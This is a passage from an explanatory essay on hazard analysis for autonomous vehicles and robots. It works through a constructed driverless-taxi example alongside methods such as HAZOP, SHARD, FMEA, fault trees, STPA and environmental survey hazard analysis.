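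BMW used a risk budget for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how each dangerous situation gets a provisional share of the total acceptable risk. The developers may have to move shares between situations once they learn how well the finished system performs in each. Besides accepting a risk or engineering it away, they can change the product. In one of the paper's examples, the sensors cannot plausibly meet the failure rate that automatic lane changes would require, so the developers drop lane changes.

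### Back-ups that fail together

In the example above either failure was enough to cause harm. Risks combine differently when two parts back each other up, because harm then requires both to fail. Suppose that the constructed taxi can detect a barrier with its camera or with its lidar, and that each misses it once in 1,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, the probability that both miss it is

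0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. An analyst would stop there without a second thought.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as dirty spray from a lorry that covers both. The shared failures alone have a probability of 0.0001. The remaining failures, 0.0009 for each sensor, are still independent:

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001008

The figure is now about 0.0001, a hundred times worse. Almost all of it comes from the spray, so better sensors hardly help. Halving each sensor's independent failures only reduces the total to 0.0001002, whereas halving the shared failures reduces it to about 0.00005.

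Shared causes are easy to overlook in a task tree because they can lie in a different branch or in another agent's tree, like the maintenance crew's crooked camera. In a skill graph, the analyst can follow the arrows down from two supposed back-ups to see whether they meet. The FAA lists other possible shared causes, including power supplies, leaking fluids, sensors that feed several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. The designer must also show that failures are independent, or the FAA counts them as a single failure. By that standard, the taxi's camera and lidar do not count as two protections until someone has examined whether spray can affect both.

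Independence is valuable because it saves an enormous amount of testing. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a car that brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

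p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to show the same thing, a hundred times as much data. Werling and colleagues assume that the sensors fail independently only for this first analysis, and that assumption needs checking. If something blinded two of the sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times higher, but there is only about a 10% chance that the 1,000 encounters would include even one such case.

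BMW's framework calls for training the three channels on separate data sets to make simultaneous failures less likely. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets developers work to less demanding integrity levels when redundant parts share a safety requirement. According to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), this requires the parts to be independent and diverse. Werling and colleagues add that each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone. They think each channel has to keep the original integrity level, because sensors that sometimes miss a pedestrian cannot do so.

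### When nobody knows p or c

Annett and Duncan studied jobs that people were already doing, so they could ask how often things went wrong. A new driverless taxi has no such record, and testing may not supply one in time. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car standing partly in the lane after the vehicle in front has steered round it. They caution that they chose their example figures for clarity, not realism. Their formula splits the cost into the chance of a collision and the chance of an injury:

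injuries per hour = situations per hour × probability that the system behaves dangerously × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

The blocked lane occurs once every 50 hours, a car that does not react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the budget allows one death per billion hours, then

0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1 = 0.000000001

and p may be at most 0.0000005. Demonstrating that directly would take about two million trials without a failure, which is not feasible on the road or on a test track.

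This calculation uses the p × c rule backwards. The developers do not know p, so they use the budget and c to work out the largest p they can allow, which becomes a requirement. Alternatively, they can assume the worst. For a tree that falls in front of the car, Werling and colleagues set p at 1, as if the car never reacted. Falling trees are so rare on German motorways that the risk is still 0.0000000006 severe injuries per hour, about 0.4% of the rate for human drivers in the same example. They accept this risk and stop dividing the task, so they do not have to work out how the car might detect a falling tree.

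Another way to handle an unknown p is to leave it out. The FAA sets the depth of analysis mainly by how severe the failure would be. For a minor failure, a review of the functions, design and installation is usually enough. A hazardous or catastrophic failure normally requires a detailed analysis, unless the equipment is simple and conventional or closely resembles a proven system. This approach suits a new machine because people can often judge what a failure would do long before they can judge how often it will happen. The FAA also warns that individually minor failures can be catastrophic in combination, so a low severity grade is not a reason to drop a task from the list.

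For a vehicle on public roads, p and c both depend on the surroundings, often on the same feature of them. Rain makes the board harder to read and lengthens the taxi's stopping distance. The invented figures below assume that half of all approaches are wet.

| Conditions (constructed example) | p | c | p × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Wet | 0.0009 | 1.5 | 0.00135 |
| Average | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0007 |

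An analyst who multiplies the average p by the average c gets 0.0005, which is within the limit of 0.0006, but the true average risk is 0.0007, which exceeds it. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates in such cases, or splitting the situation into narrower ones. The FAA is stricter about failures that occur only in certain phases of a flight. The aircraft should meet the risk limit during those phases, and the applicant may not average the risk over the whole flight. By the same reasoning, the taxi would have to meet its limit in the wet, where its risk is more than twice the limit. If it cannot, the firm can remove wet roads from the operational design domain (ODD).

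The cost can also depend on luck. If the taxi enters the open lane while the board shows "stop", nothing happens when the lane is empty, but people may die when a lorry is coming. A test driver who has seen the taxi do this twenty times without consequences could easily set c too low. The analyst should estimate c from what the taxi could meet, weighted by how often it will meet each hazard or an empty lane, rather than from what happened in the trials.

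### Components that match no task

The lowest-level tasks in the table above had separate owners because the hypothetical taxi has separate software for detecting objects, reading signs and mapping lanes. An end-to-end driving network replaces these modules and may have no parts that correspond to them. If it drives past a "stop" board, engineers cannot simply look up whether it missed the board or misread it.

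Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, distinguish two kinds of end-to-end system. A modular system has separate, explicitly connected parts for jobs such as perception and planning, but they are trained together. A monolithic system is a single model from sensors to controls. Kou and colleagues point out that traditional hazard analysis needs a clear view of what the components do and how they interact. They extend a method that looks for unsafe control actions, applying it both to the modules inside the network and to the network's development, from gathering scenes and data to training and testing. Some of the causes they find arise during development rather than in the running car, such as an incomplete choice of scenes that biases the training data. In the constructed example, the taxi might misread the board because its training scenes contained hardly any boards, and dividing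 task 2.1 further would not reveal that cause.

Their study focuses on the modular kind. Even for that kind, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that assuring modules one by one will reach its limits in fully autonomous driving, but it sees the use of data to define the connections between learned modules as a basis for further work.

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, propose a structure for the safety case of Wayve's monolithic system, which uses one neural network for all driving tasks. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Chen and colleagues divide the argument by the work of developing the car, not by what the car does. It has three phases (requirements, testing, and monitoring after release), which contain 15 stages. They then divide each stage by the people,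 tools, methods, materials and organisational surroundings involved, and add a separate argument for each that someone has measured its quality. A complete case would have at least 150 parts.

Such a case can use the testers' CVs as evidence that qualified people tested the car. That is a reason to trust the test results, but it does not show that the car stops for a road worker. The case covers the car's behaviour through documents that set out what the car must do and where, which reviewers must judge to be complete and correct. A task tree is one way to write those documents.

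In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) study SimLingo, a model that drives a car in a simulator using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. They divide the claim "SimLingo is sufficiently safe" into goals such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and then by situation, such as being at an intersection or reversing. They continue until concrete evidence can support each goal, which amounts to another stop rule. This makes every lowest-level goal testable in some sense. But the evidence can be too coarse, because a good overall score at intersections would support the goal for intersections even if the car regularly failed at one type. Their nine situations also don't include roadworks.

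These approaches suggest that an analyst should keep the lowest-level tasks when the vehicle has no matching parts, but use them as tests of the whole vehicle. To tell whether the car missed the board or misread it, a team can repeat the same drive with the board showing "stop", showing "go" and absent, and compare what the car does. If it drives past "stop" exactly as it does with no board, it has probably missed the board or learned to ignore it. The owner can be whoever is responsible for the training data and tests for that situation, since that person can change the outcome.

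The evidence from such tests has limits. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public case for the safety of these networks still rests mostly on benchmark results, not guarantees, and expects that practical systems will need additional software to monitor or constrain the network while it drives. In the constructed taxi, a small separate program could read the board and block any path past the first cone while the board shows "stop". Task 2.1.2 would then have a separate component again, with its own failures to examine. However, if that program used the same camera as the network, both would share a cause of failure.

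### Detail and effort

Analysis takes time from people who have other work. One client told Human Reliability Associates that its workshops required three to four days with staff, and that it struggled to get that much of their time. The consultants, who sell this kind of help, expected to halve the time by drafting the analysis beforehand and using specialist software.

Human Reliability Associates describe a scale of five levels of thoroughness. At the quick end, the team does no real task analysis and works from the written procedures. In the middle, it analyses the whole task and considers the main ways each step could fail. At the thorough end, it considers every relevant failure of every step, and staff give numerical ratings to the conditions that make failure more likely. An analysis that goes into depth only where someone has already spotted a critical risk is at the second level,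 near the quick end. This is awkward for the p × c rule, because analysts who follow it do much the same thing. Human Reliability Associates do not recommend one level for everybody, because the right one depends on the task, its risks and what regulators expect.

The University of York's *Identifying hazards*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems in healthcare, assumes that extra detail brings diminishing returns, but warns that some subtle interactions and unintended consequences may appear only at a fine level of detail. A rule that decides whether to divide a task further based on what is visible at the coarser level could therefore miss them.

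Suppose the constructed taxi's software keeps a board's last reading for up to three seconds when something hides the board, so that a passing van does not disrupt it. The taxi is approaching at 50 km/h and has been reading "go" when a van hides the board. The taxi is then 60 metres from the first cone. The worker turns the board to "stop" when the taxi is 55 metres from the cone, which leaves enough room to stop. The van moves out of the way two and a half seconds after first hiding the board. By then the taxi is 25 metres from the cone, and it needs 46 metres to stop.

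Tasks 2.1.1, 2.1.2 and 2.1.3 all met their requirements: the taxi found the board, read it correctly whenever it could see it, and assigned it to the right lane. An analyst who applied the p × c rule to each task would have stopped dividing there. The fault lies in a smaller task that nobody wrote down: keeping a reading while the board is out of sight. It would therefore be sensible to divide further wherever one task relies on an earlier task's result, even if both are within their budgets, and to ask how old that result is allowed to be.

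## How the lowest-level capabilities are checked for hazards

Once the analyst has finished dividing the tasks, each lowest-level task has an owner and a requirement, but nobody has yet worked through how it could fail. The failures listed for tasks 2.1.1 to 2.1.3, such as missing a board behind a parked van, were just the ones that came to mind. Safety engineers use standard lists of failure types so that finding failures depends less on what people happen to think of.

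### Three ways for a function to fail

The aircraft industry's method is functional hazard assessment (FHA). As Dogramadzi and colleagues describe it, the analyst takes each function in the specification and supposes three things about it in turn:

- it does not operate when it should
- it operates when it should not
- it operates wrongly, or misleads the people who rely on it.

The analyst drops implausible cases and describes the others precisely. The same failure can be harmless in one phase of a flight and fatal in another, so the analyst works out the consequences separately for take-off, cruise, landing and so on. The severity of each consequence depends mainly on how many people it would injure and how badly.

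The stages of the taxi's journey through the example roadworks serve the same purpose as flight phases. Suppose the taxi stops unnecessarily. On the approach, the car behind might run into it. Beside the cones, it would block the only open lane when the worker lets the oncoming traffic through. An analyst who considered only the approach would probably treat an unnecessary stop as a safe mistake.

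### Guidewords

Chemical engineers developed a different approach, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team takes whatever crosses the system's boundary, such as liquid, energy, force or data, and applies guidewords to it like "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of", "other than", "early" and "late". Some combinations make no sense, so the team first agrees on what each guideword means for each kind of flow. For example, a temperature can only be too high or too low, but a flow of liquid can also stop, run backwards or carry contamination.

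Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that FHA and HAZOP should lead to the same hazards, because a fault inside a system cannot hurt anyone unless it changes how the system behaves towards the outside world. That is true at the moment of harm, but an analyst who relies on it could overlook a fault that has not yet changed the system's behaviour. If the constructed taxi's lidar fails while its camera still works, the taxi behaves as before but has lost its backup.

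The University of York adapted HAZOP for computers in a method called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). Its guidewords come from a survey of software failures and describe what can go wrong with a service that one part provides to another:

- omission: the service does not arrive when it should
- commission: it arrives when it should not
- early and late: it arrives at the wrong time
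- coarse: its value is one that could never be right
- subtle: its value is plausible but wrong.

These words suit a task tree because every task provides something to the tasks that follow. The table applies all six words to Task 2.1 (reading signs, signals and barriers), which provides a meaning and a lane for each device.

| Guideword | What task 2.1 does (constructed example) | Consequence | Safety requirement |
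|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Gives no reading for the board, because a van hides it | The taxi enters the open lane against "stop" | If both directions share one lane and the taxi has no reading for a board or signal, it shall report "unclear" |
| Commission | Reads a board that is not in use, such as one lying in the back of a lorry | The taxi brakes for no reason, and the car behind hits it | The taxi shall obey a board only if a road worker is holding it upright |
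| Early | Reports "go" while the worker is still turning the board | The taxi pulls out before the oncoming traffic has cleared | The taxi shall report "go" only after two seconds of consistent readings |
| Late | Reads "stop" correctly, but only 30 m before the first cone at 50 km/h | The taxi cannot stop in time | If the taxi has no steady reading by 46 m before the first cone, it shall start to brake |
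| Coarse | Reports a temporary limit of 300 km/h | The taxi speeds up, unless something rejects the figure | The taxi shall reject any limit that the road authority does not use, and report "unclear" |
| Subtle | Reads "stop" as "go" | The taxi meets oncoming traffic head-on | The taxi shall make this error at most once in 10,000 approaches, and shall never enter the open lane while it detects an oncoming vehicle there |

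Coarse and subtle errors need different defences. A check against a list of legal speed limits will catch a reading of 300 km/h, but a mistaken "go" would pass this kind of check because "go" is a legal reading. To catch that error, the taxi needs other evidence, such as the lorry coming towards it.

The requirements can also create new failures. If a worker props the board against a barrier and steps back, a taxi that follows the commission requirement will ignore the board even though it is still in use. The two-second wait in the "early" row also delays every correct reading. An analyst should therefore apply the six words again to each new requirement.

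Guidewords can sometimes replace a further level of division. An analyst who applied "late" to every change in the reading, not just the first, would have asked what happens if the change from "go" to "stop" reaches the taxi two seconds after the worker turns the board. This delay leads to the same hazard as when a van hid the board and the taxi kept its old "go" reading.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Applying six words to each of the 1,600 lowest-level tasks in the published tree of driving produces 9,600 questions, which would take a whole team 1,600 hours at ten minutes per question. The Bristol researchers found the process so slow that they applied the words to only part of their robot waiter.

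### From failure modes to fault trees

When a detailed design exists, engineers can examine more specific failures. They usually use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each part could fail, why, and with what result. Dogramadzi and colleagues report an FMEA that starts from tasks instead of parts, for a robot that helps a human rescuer search a collapsed building. The rescuer steers the robot remotely until it detects a victim, and then hands the robot pieces of rubble to carry away.

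The designers had assumed that the rescuer would know how large a piece the robot could grip. A tired rescuer might not, so the robot also needs software that assesses each piece before taking it. To look for other problems of this kind, the team used HTA to find the tasks in which the person and the robot interact, and then listed the failure modes of those tasks. For task 1.1, steering the robot remotely, the published part of the table contains five rows:

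| Failure mode | Cause | Origin | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox | The operator does not understand the robot's situation | Human | Marginal |
| Paradox | A range or proximity sensor is faulty | Hardware | Marginal |
| Incomplete input | The rescuer is out of view | Human | Marginal |
| Delayed input | The radio link is slow or interrupted | Hardware | Marginal |
| No input | The camera does not work | Hardware | Critical |

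A "paradox" occurs when the operator sends the robot somewhere and its obstacle avoidance stops it from going there. In the first row, the command arrived and the software avoided an obstacle, so nothing was broken. An FMEA that went through the robot's parts one by one would probably have missed this. It appears here because the task involves both the operator and the robot.

The team then drew a fault tree for each failure mode and simplified it with Boolean algebra to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the failure.

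The constructed taxi can illustrate why this is useful. Suppose it drives into the path of an oncoming lorry only if it misreads the board and also fails to detect the lorry. It can misread the board because low sun blinds the camera (G) or because of a recognition error (R). If it looks for the lorry with the same camera, it can miss it because of the sun (G) or because of a detection error (D). So

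collision = (G OR R) AND (G OR D) = G OR (R AND D)

The simplification makes it obvious that low sun alone is enough to make the taxi crash, although two failures seemed necessary before. The analyst can see this without knowing how likely any of the events are.

The Bristol team stopped at this qualitative stage. To calculate the probability of a failure, they would have needed a probability for every basic event. Manufacturers test hardware and publish reliability figures, but failure rates for software and human error are much harder to find. Even the hardware figures might not hold in the dust and heat of a disaster site. The scenario was also easier than most, because the team could predict all the basic events in advance. Dogramadzi and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that for a fully autonomous robot.

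A taxi company is in a somewhat better position, because it can drive past the board thousands of times and count the errors. But the count applies only to the conditions it tested, and the result of a fault tree that combines one measured figure with five guesses is still a guess.

### Guidewords for software that learns

A description such as "reads 'stop' as 'go'" identifies a failure usefully but does not help anyone repair a neural network. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend guidewords to the way such software is made. They divide the system into three levels, from top to bottom, and analyse each separately: the whole machine; the development of the learned component, from collecting data to deploying the model; and the inside of the model. They call a problem at either of the two lower levels a "latent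 hazard" because it can hurt someone only through the machine.

Qi and colleagues tried this on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the top level, the deviation "no action" can occur when the camera sends no data. The vehicle then does nothing, and the current carries it away on an erratic course. An acoustic guidance system could act as a back-up. At the middle level, "wrong label" means that someone labelled the training images incorrectly, which makes the finished model less accurate. Qi and colleagues also had to adapt the vocabulary, so that "less" means too little data, and add words such as "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered.

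The middle level would be valuable for the constructed taxi. A stop/go board has "stop" on one side and "go" on the other, so a photograph taken from behind the worker shows the instruction for the opposite direction. If the labellers record what the worker is telling "the traffic", some of the labels will be wrong for a car on the photographer's side. An analyst who applied "wrong" to the step "label the images" has a fair chance of noticing this problem, which is easy to fix by giving the labellers a clearer instruction.

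The analysis is less convincing at the bottom level. HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, but nobody specifies what an individual layer of a neural network should do, so the published entries are rather general. For example, the entry for "imprecise extracting" of features gives too few layers as the cause and adding more as the remedy. Qi and colleagues allow the team to skip this level if it has found and dealt with all the hazards at higher levels, which seems sensible.

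They have not worked out how to connect the levels. One suggestion is to look for the same guideword at different levels, so that "no localisation" in the model might explain "no action" by the vehicle. This fails when two experts choose different words for the same thing. They also sketch a network of causes with probabilities, but the probabilities are only illustrative. They do not compare the results with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so it is unclear how much the extra levels contribute.

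### When every part works

A more fundamental objection is that accidents can happen when every part does what it should, and an analyst who examines the parts one at a time will not foresee them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued this. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that analysing a system piece by piece works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and are not subject to feedback loops or other indirect influences, and if examining their interactions two at a time is enough. They think these conditions held closely enough for older electromechanical machines but do not hold for systems full of software. They count HAZOP and fault trees among the methods that depend on these conditions.

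One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs had to detect the landing so that the software could switch off the engines. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded, which was normal, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software engineers had also started the program early to spread the load on the processor. The program took the false signals for a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, legs and software had all worked as intended.

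Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Kou and colleagues extended to end-to-end driving networks. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of controllers, human or machine, that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why a controller might act in these dangerous ways, including a mistaken picture of the situation.

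The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel makes a related criticism. In his functional resonance analysis method, the analyst describes each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, and looks for places where these connect one function to another. Through these connections, everyday variation in several functions can add up to something dangerous even if no function fails, much as small, well-timed pushes can make a swing go very high.

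Leveson and Thomas go further and write that decomposition cannot identify causes like the one that destroyed the lander, which seems too strong. An analyst who applied the SHARD guide word "commission" to the touchdown signal would have asked what happens if the signal arrives before the spacecraft has landed. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the team would also have needed to list the signal for examination, but the question is routine in SHARD.

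Another of their examples is harder to answer. To prevent theft, a car rental company in Washington state fitted a device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ship's movement set off the devices, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had removed the cars. "Commission" would lead an analyst to ask what happens if the device operates when nobody is stealing the car. For one car, the result is an annoyed customer. The analyst would foresee the disruption to the ferry service only by considering what happens when the cars are on a ferry.

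Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes found with the older methods and many more, in less time and for less money. However, Leveson developed STPA, and the evidence they cite consists of presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Qi and colleagues prefer to start from HAZOP because it is easier to carry out and to explain.

HTA is also less like a parts list than a fault tree is. Each operation contains its own feedback loop, and the plans record which tasks wait for others, which run at the same time and what happens when a result is "unclear". The plans do not record side effects, though. Under Plan 0 in the constructed example, the taxi controls its speed throughout, but the plan does not show how braking affects the taxi's ability to steer.

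### Combining the methods on a mammography robot

Safety engineers can combine hazard analysis methods. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses SHARD and STPA together on MammoBot, a two-armed robot designed to support patients during breast screening. Patients have to hold a strenuous position during the X-ray, and some people, including many wheelchair users, cannot. Staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation.

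The researchers first modelled the whole procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with relevant disabilities, and consulted the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. The model is a flowchart of actions and decisions rather than an HTA, but it also gives the analysts a list of items to examine. A group that also included computer scientists and lawyers then applied five guidewords to each item, with "coarse" and "subtle" merged into "value". They left out combinations that added nothing, such as a premature answer to a purely logical decision, which is just a wrong answer.

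This produced 77 possible deviations at 18 steps and decisions, and the researchers rated 33 of them as high hazards. Of the 12 cases in which something happens too early, they rated seven as high, including moving the arms before the patient is ready. Of the 14 cases in which something happens too late, they rated only two as high: noticing a fault late and responding late to a request to stop. Waiting is usually safe for a robot that is standing still but not for a taxi at 50 km/h, so an analyst cannot assume that a ranking of guidewords for one machine will apply to another.

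The researchers then used STPA to identify 35 unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient, such as approving a movement without checking its safety margins, or moving before the arms have returned to rest. They also found seven errors that could happen at almost any stage, including trusting the automation too much.

The two analyses changed all 19 original requirements and added eight. For example, the robot originally had to respond to commands in under a second. Now it must first check that the patient is ready and in a valid position, and the one-second limit applies only after that. Of the 27 changes and additions, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both.

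These figures suggest, but do not prove, that each method found things the other would have missed. The researchers deliberately limited STPA to human actions rather than repeat the work on technical faults, so an STPA of the entire system might also have found many of the 13. To find out, two separate teams would have to analyse the same robot, each using a different method. Stefanakos and colleagues also point out that they worked from a model and expert opinion, not from a robot in use, and that their hazard ratings are qualitative.

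Even with both methods, sensible requirements can conflict. After a fault or an interruption, the arms must move to a posture in which they are soft and apply little force, so that they don't squeeze the patient. But a patient who says "stop" halfway through a movement may still be leaning on the arms, and the researchers rate losing support then as a high hazard. They recommend a safe range of stiffness for releasing the patient at the end of a session, and the same range would presumably have to apply here.

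### When path and speed conflict

The constructed taxi can provide a fairer test of the methods than accidents whose causes everyone already knows. Suppose the road bends just before the works, and rain has mixed with mud from the lorries. The worker's board shows "go". Task 3 chooses a path round the bend and into the open lane. The bend has a radius of 36 metres and the taxi is travelling at 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h, so the sideways acceleration is

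12² / 36 = 4 m/s²

The tyres can provide 4.5 m/s² on this surface, so the path is acceptable. The worker then turns the board to "stop" while the taxi is 40 metres from the first cone. The taxi needs 36 metres to stop if it takes one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². Task 4 therefore brakes at 3 m/s², which is also acceptable.

However, the tyres have to provide the grip for turning and braking at the same time. The two forces act at right angles, so the total is

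√(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s²

This is more than 4.5, and the taxi slides out of its lane even though its path and braking were right and it read the board correctly and in time.

Applying guidewords to each task separately is unlikely to reveal this, because neither the path nor the braking is missing, late or wrong. An analyst using the guideword "subtle" might find it by asking whether 3 m/s² could be a plausible but wrong value, but only if they also considered the bend, which belongs to another task.

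The plan is more helpful because it shows which tasks overlap. Under plan 0, the taxi controls its speed throughout, including while it follows a path, so an analyst can ask what the two tasks share. Both use grip, and Hollnagel's method has a heading for such resources.

STPA should lead to the hazard more directly, since the analyst has to ask when braking would be dangerous, and "in a bend, on mud" is a natural answer. But it doesn't guarantee that the analyst will find the hazard. Yang, Di and colleagues applied STPA to a system that drives a car on the highway in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*. Their sample of ten unsafe control actions includes too much or too little "longitudinal or lateral" control, where longitudinal means braking and accelerating and lateral means steering. A list in that form covers too much braking and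 too much steering, but not braking and steering at the same moment when the amount of each is acceptable on its own.

Yang and colleagues also show how such a conflict can arise without any controller being responsible for it. In their design, one controller decides on a manoeuvre and passes a path to a second. The second controller follows the path as closely as possible without judging whether it is safe, because the first has already done so. This keeps each job small enough to verify. It also means that if the first controller approved the constructed taxi's path assuming a steady speed, no controller checks the path again when the taxi brakes.

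The requirement that prevents the slide belongs to neither task 3 nor task 4. The analyst should attach it to their parent, task 0, and give it a single owner: turning and braking together shall never need more grip than the road provides. To keep 3 m/s² in reserve for braking, the taxi may use at most

√(4.5² − 3²) ≈ 3.35 m/s²

for turning, so it has to enter the bend at just under 40 km/h instead of 43.

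Even this is not quite enough if the road slopes downhill. On a 5% downhill gradient, gravity accelerates the taxi forward at about 0.5 m/s², so the tyres must provide 3.5 m/s² to slow it at 3 m/s². The total is then about 4.8 m/s², and the taxi slides again. An analyst who compared the tasks in the tree two at a time would miss this, because the slope is not one of the tasks.

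## Capabilities that an analysis of the intended job leaves out

In the constructed taxi example, the analyst divided a single job, passing roadworks, so the tree contains only what that job involves. It omits other events the taxi might meet, such as a loose horse on the road or a police officer stepping out from behind the cones with a raised hand. An analyst could apply every guideword to every task in the tree without thinking of either. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory noticed this problem in 2011 while analysing their robot waiter.

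### The robot waiter

Dogramadzi and colleagues were contributing to ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots that includes a list of common hazards. They hoped to find more hazards for the list by analysing one design, which they did not expect to build. They also wanted to know how suitable established methods would be for an autonomous machine.

The tree below sets out their HTA, with only task 3 divided:

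```
0  Deliver ordered drink to customer
   |
   +-- 1  Wait for new customer
   +-- 2  Get order
   +-- 3  Get drink
   |      +-- 3.1  Go to drink location
   |      +-- 3.2  Pick up drink
   +-- 4  Deliver drink
   +-- 5  Resolve customer satisfaction
   +-- 6  Resolve missing or unavailable drink
   +-- 7  Resolve missing customer
```

Under plan 0, the robot normally does tasks 1 to 5 in order. If the drink is not at the bar, it does task 6, which begins with telling the bartender. If the customer has gone, it does task 7, in which it searches the nearby tables for a fixed time and then takes the drink back to the bar. Tasks 6 and 7 cover only problems with serving drinks.

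Each design assumption saves the robot a task, as long as it holds. The robot is assumed to have one arm, carry one drink at a time in an internal compartment, and wait for customers to call it. Drinks stand in known places on the bar, in plastic bottles or lidded polystyrene cups without handles. The floor is flat and on a single storey, and spills at the bar never reach the main floor because the table has drainage or the staff clean up promptly. The team also listed five places where the robot might work, including a restaurant, a conference and a home, but few homes have bar staff to clean up spills.

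The team then used a NASA model of how an autonomous agent perceives, plans, acts and communicates to work out which internal processes each task would require. Scanning the room, for example, counts as "reactive" behaviour and taking an order as "social" behaviour, and each type uses different processes. This let the team identify possible causes for each failure before anyone had chosen hardware.

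In six sessions between April and June 2011, the researchers applied the SHARD guidewords to part of this model. The results for task 3.2, picking up the drink, were sensible. If the arm doesn't move, the customer gets no drink and nobody is hurt. If the gripper holds the cup too weakly, the cup may slip later and spill on the floor. If the compartment door stays shut, the arm may smash into it and leave sharp pieces for people to step on. In response, they wrote safety requirements, such as proximity sensors around the arm and a gripper in which a cup cannot spin.

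The discussions kept drifting away from the guidewords. The team found it very difficult to judge how serious a failure was without knowing what the robot might run into. If the robot crosses the room too fast, hitting a child is far worse than hitting a chair. The guidewords helped the team find a wide range of internal errors, but none of them prompted anyone to ask what else was in the room. The only things outside the robot that came up were those already in the job, such as the customer and the bar.

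Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in earlier work. One published analysis covered a robotic walking aid that can drive itself across a room to a seated user, but the analysis recorded no hazards involving anything in the room unrelated to the task. They warn that guideword sets look so complete that a manufacturer may believe its hazard analysis is complete too.

### Mission and non-mission tasks

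Their explanation was that they had specified only half of what the robot had to do, and perhaps much less. A mission task is one that a system must perform to do its intended job, such as taking an order. A non-mission task lies outside that job, but the system must perform it to exist safely in its surroundings. For the robot waiter, non-mission tasks include going round a handbag on the floor and stopping when a toddler grabs its arm.

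Dogramadzi and colleagues also say that mission tasks handle interactions that are likely on most missions, while non-mission tasks handle those that are foreseeable but not expected often. This description doesn't always agree with the first. For example, a robot in a busy bar has to avoid customers' feet on every trip, but avoiding feet appears nowhere in its HTA. The first description is more useful for listing capabilities, because an analyst who relied on frequency might assume that the tree already covers every common interaction.

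They suggest that non-mission tasks may well make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot does. Their evidence is how quickly such interactions multiplied in the sessions, but they give no count. A later study at the same laboratory, of a robot that guides care home residents, allows a rough comparison. Its HTA has 16 lowest-level tasks, while its list of things the robot might meet has more than 70 entries, from spilt beads to robot pets. But each entry doesn't necessarily require a separate capability, since a robot that can stop for anything solid in its path has dealt with dozens of them at once. The claim is therefore plausible for interactions, but this comparison doesn't prove it for capabilities.

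They also think the ability to handle non-mission interactions may distinguish an autonomous system from an automatic one. A driverless railway is automatic because its designers have kept other things off the track or left people to supervise it. A rover on another planet is autonomous because it works on unprepared ground with nobody there to help. The more of these interactions a system handles without human help or prepared surroundings, the more autonomous it is. This differs from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's definition, which depends on who makes the decisions, and it has the practical advantage that engineers can see from it how changing the surroundings could shorten the list of capabilities. For example, a care home can put a gate across the stairs, and a taxi firm can keep its taxis off certain roads, though it cannot fence off the street.

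The extra tasks cost money to design, and the Bristol team expected finding them to become the largest part of the analysis. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy similarly says that, for robots in healthcare, a study of the technology and its primary task gives a quite different picture from one that also covers secondary tasks and the setting, such as the path a patient takes through a hospital.

### Surveying the surroundings

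The team's remedy was Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA). The analyst lists the things in the robot's surroundings, including those unrelated to the job, and asks how each one could lead to the robot being harmed or causing harm. The analyst then does the usual analysis of internal failures.

A list of everything in a café would never end, so ESHA uses classes. The examples below come from the care home study.

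| Class | Subclasses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas; surfaces; terrain features; ambient conditions; other | Lift; polished tiles; full-height mirror; leaking gas |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point; linear; surface; volumetric (immovable, movable or moving) | Vacuum cleaner as a source of noise; cable; spilt water; wheelchair |
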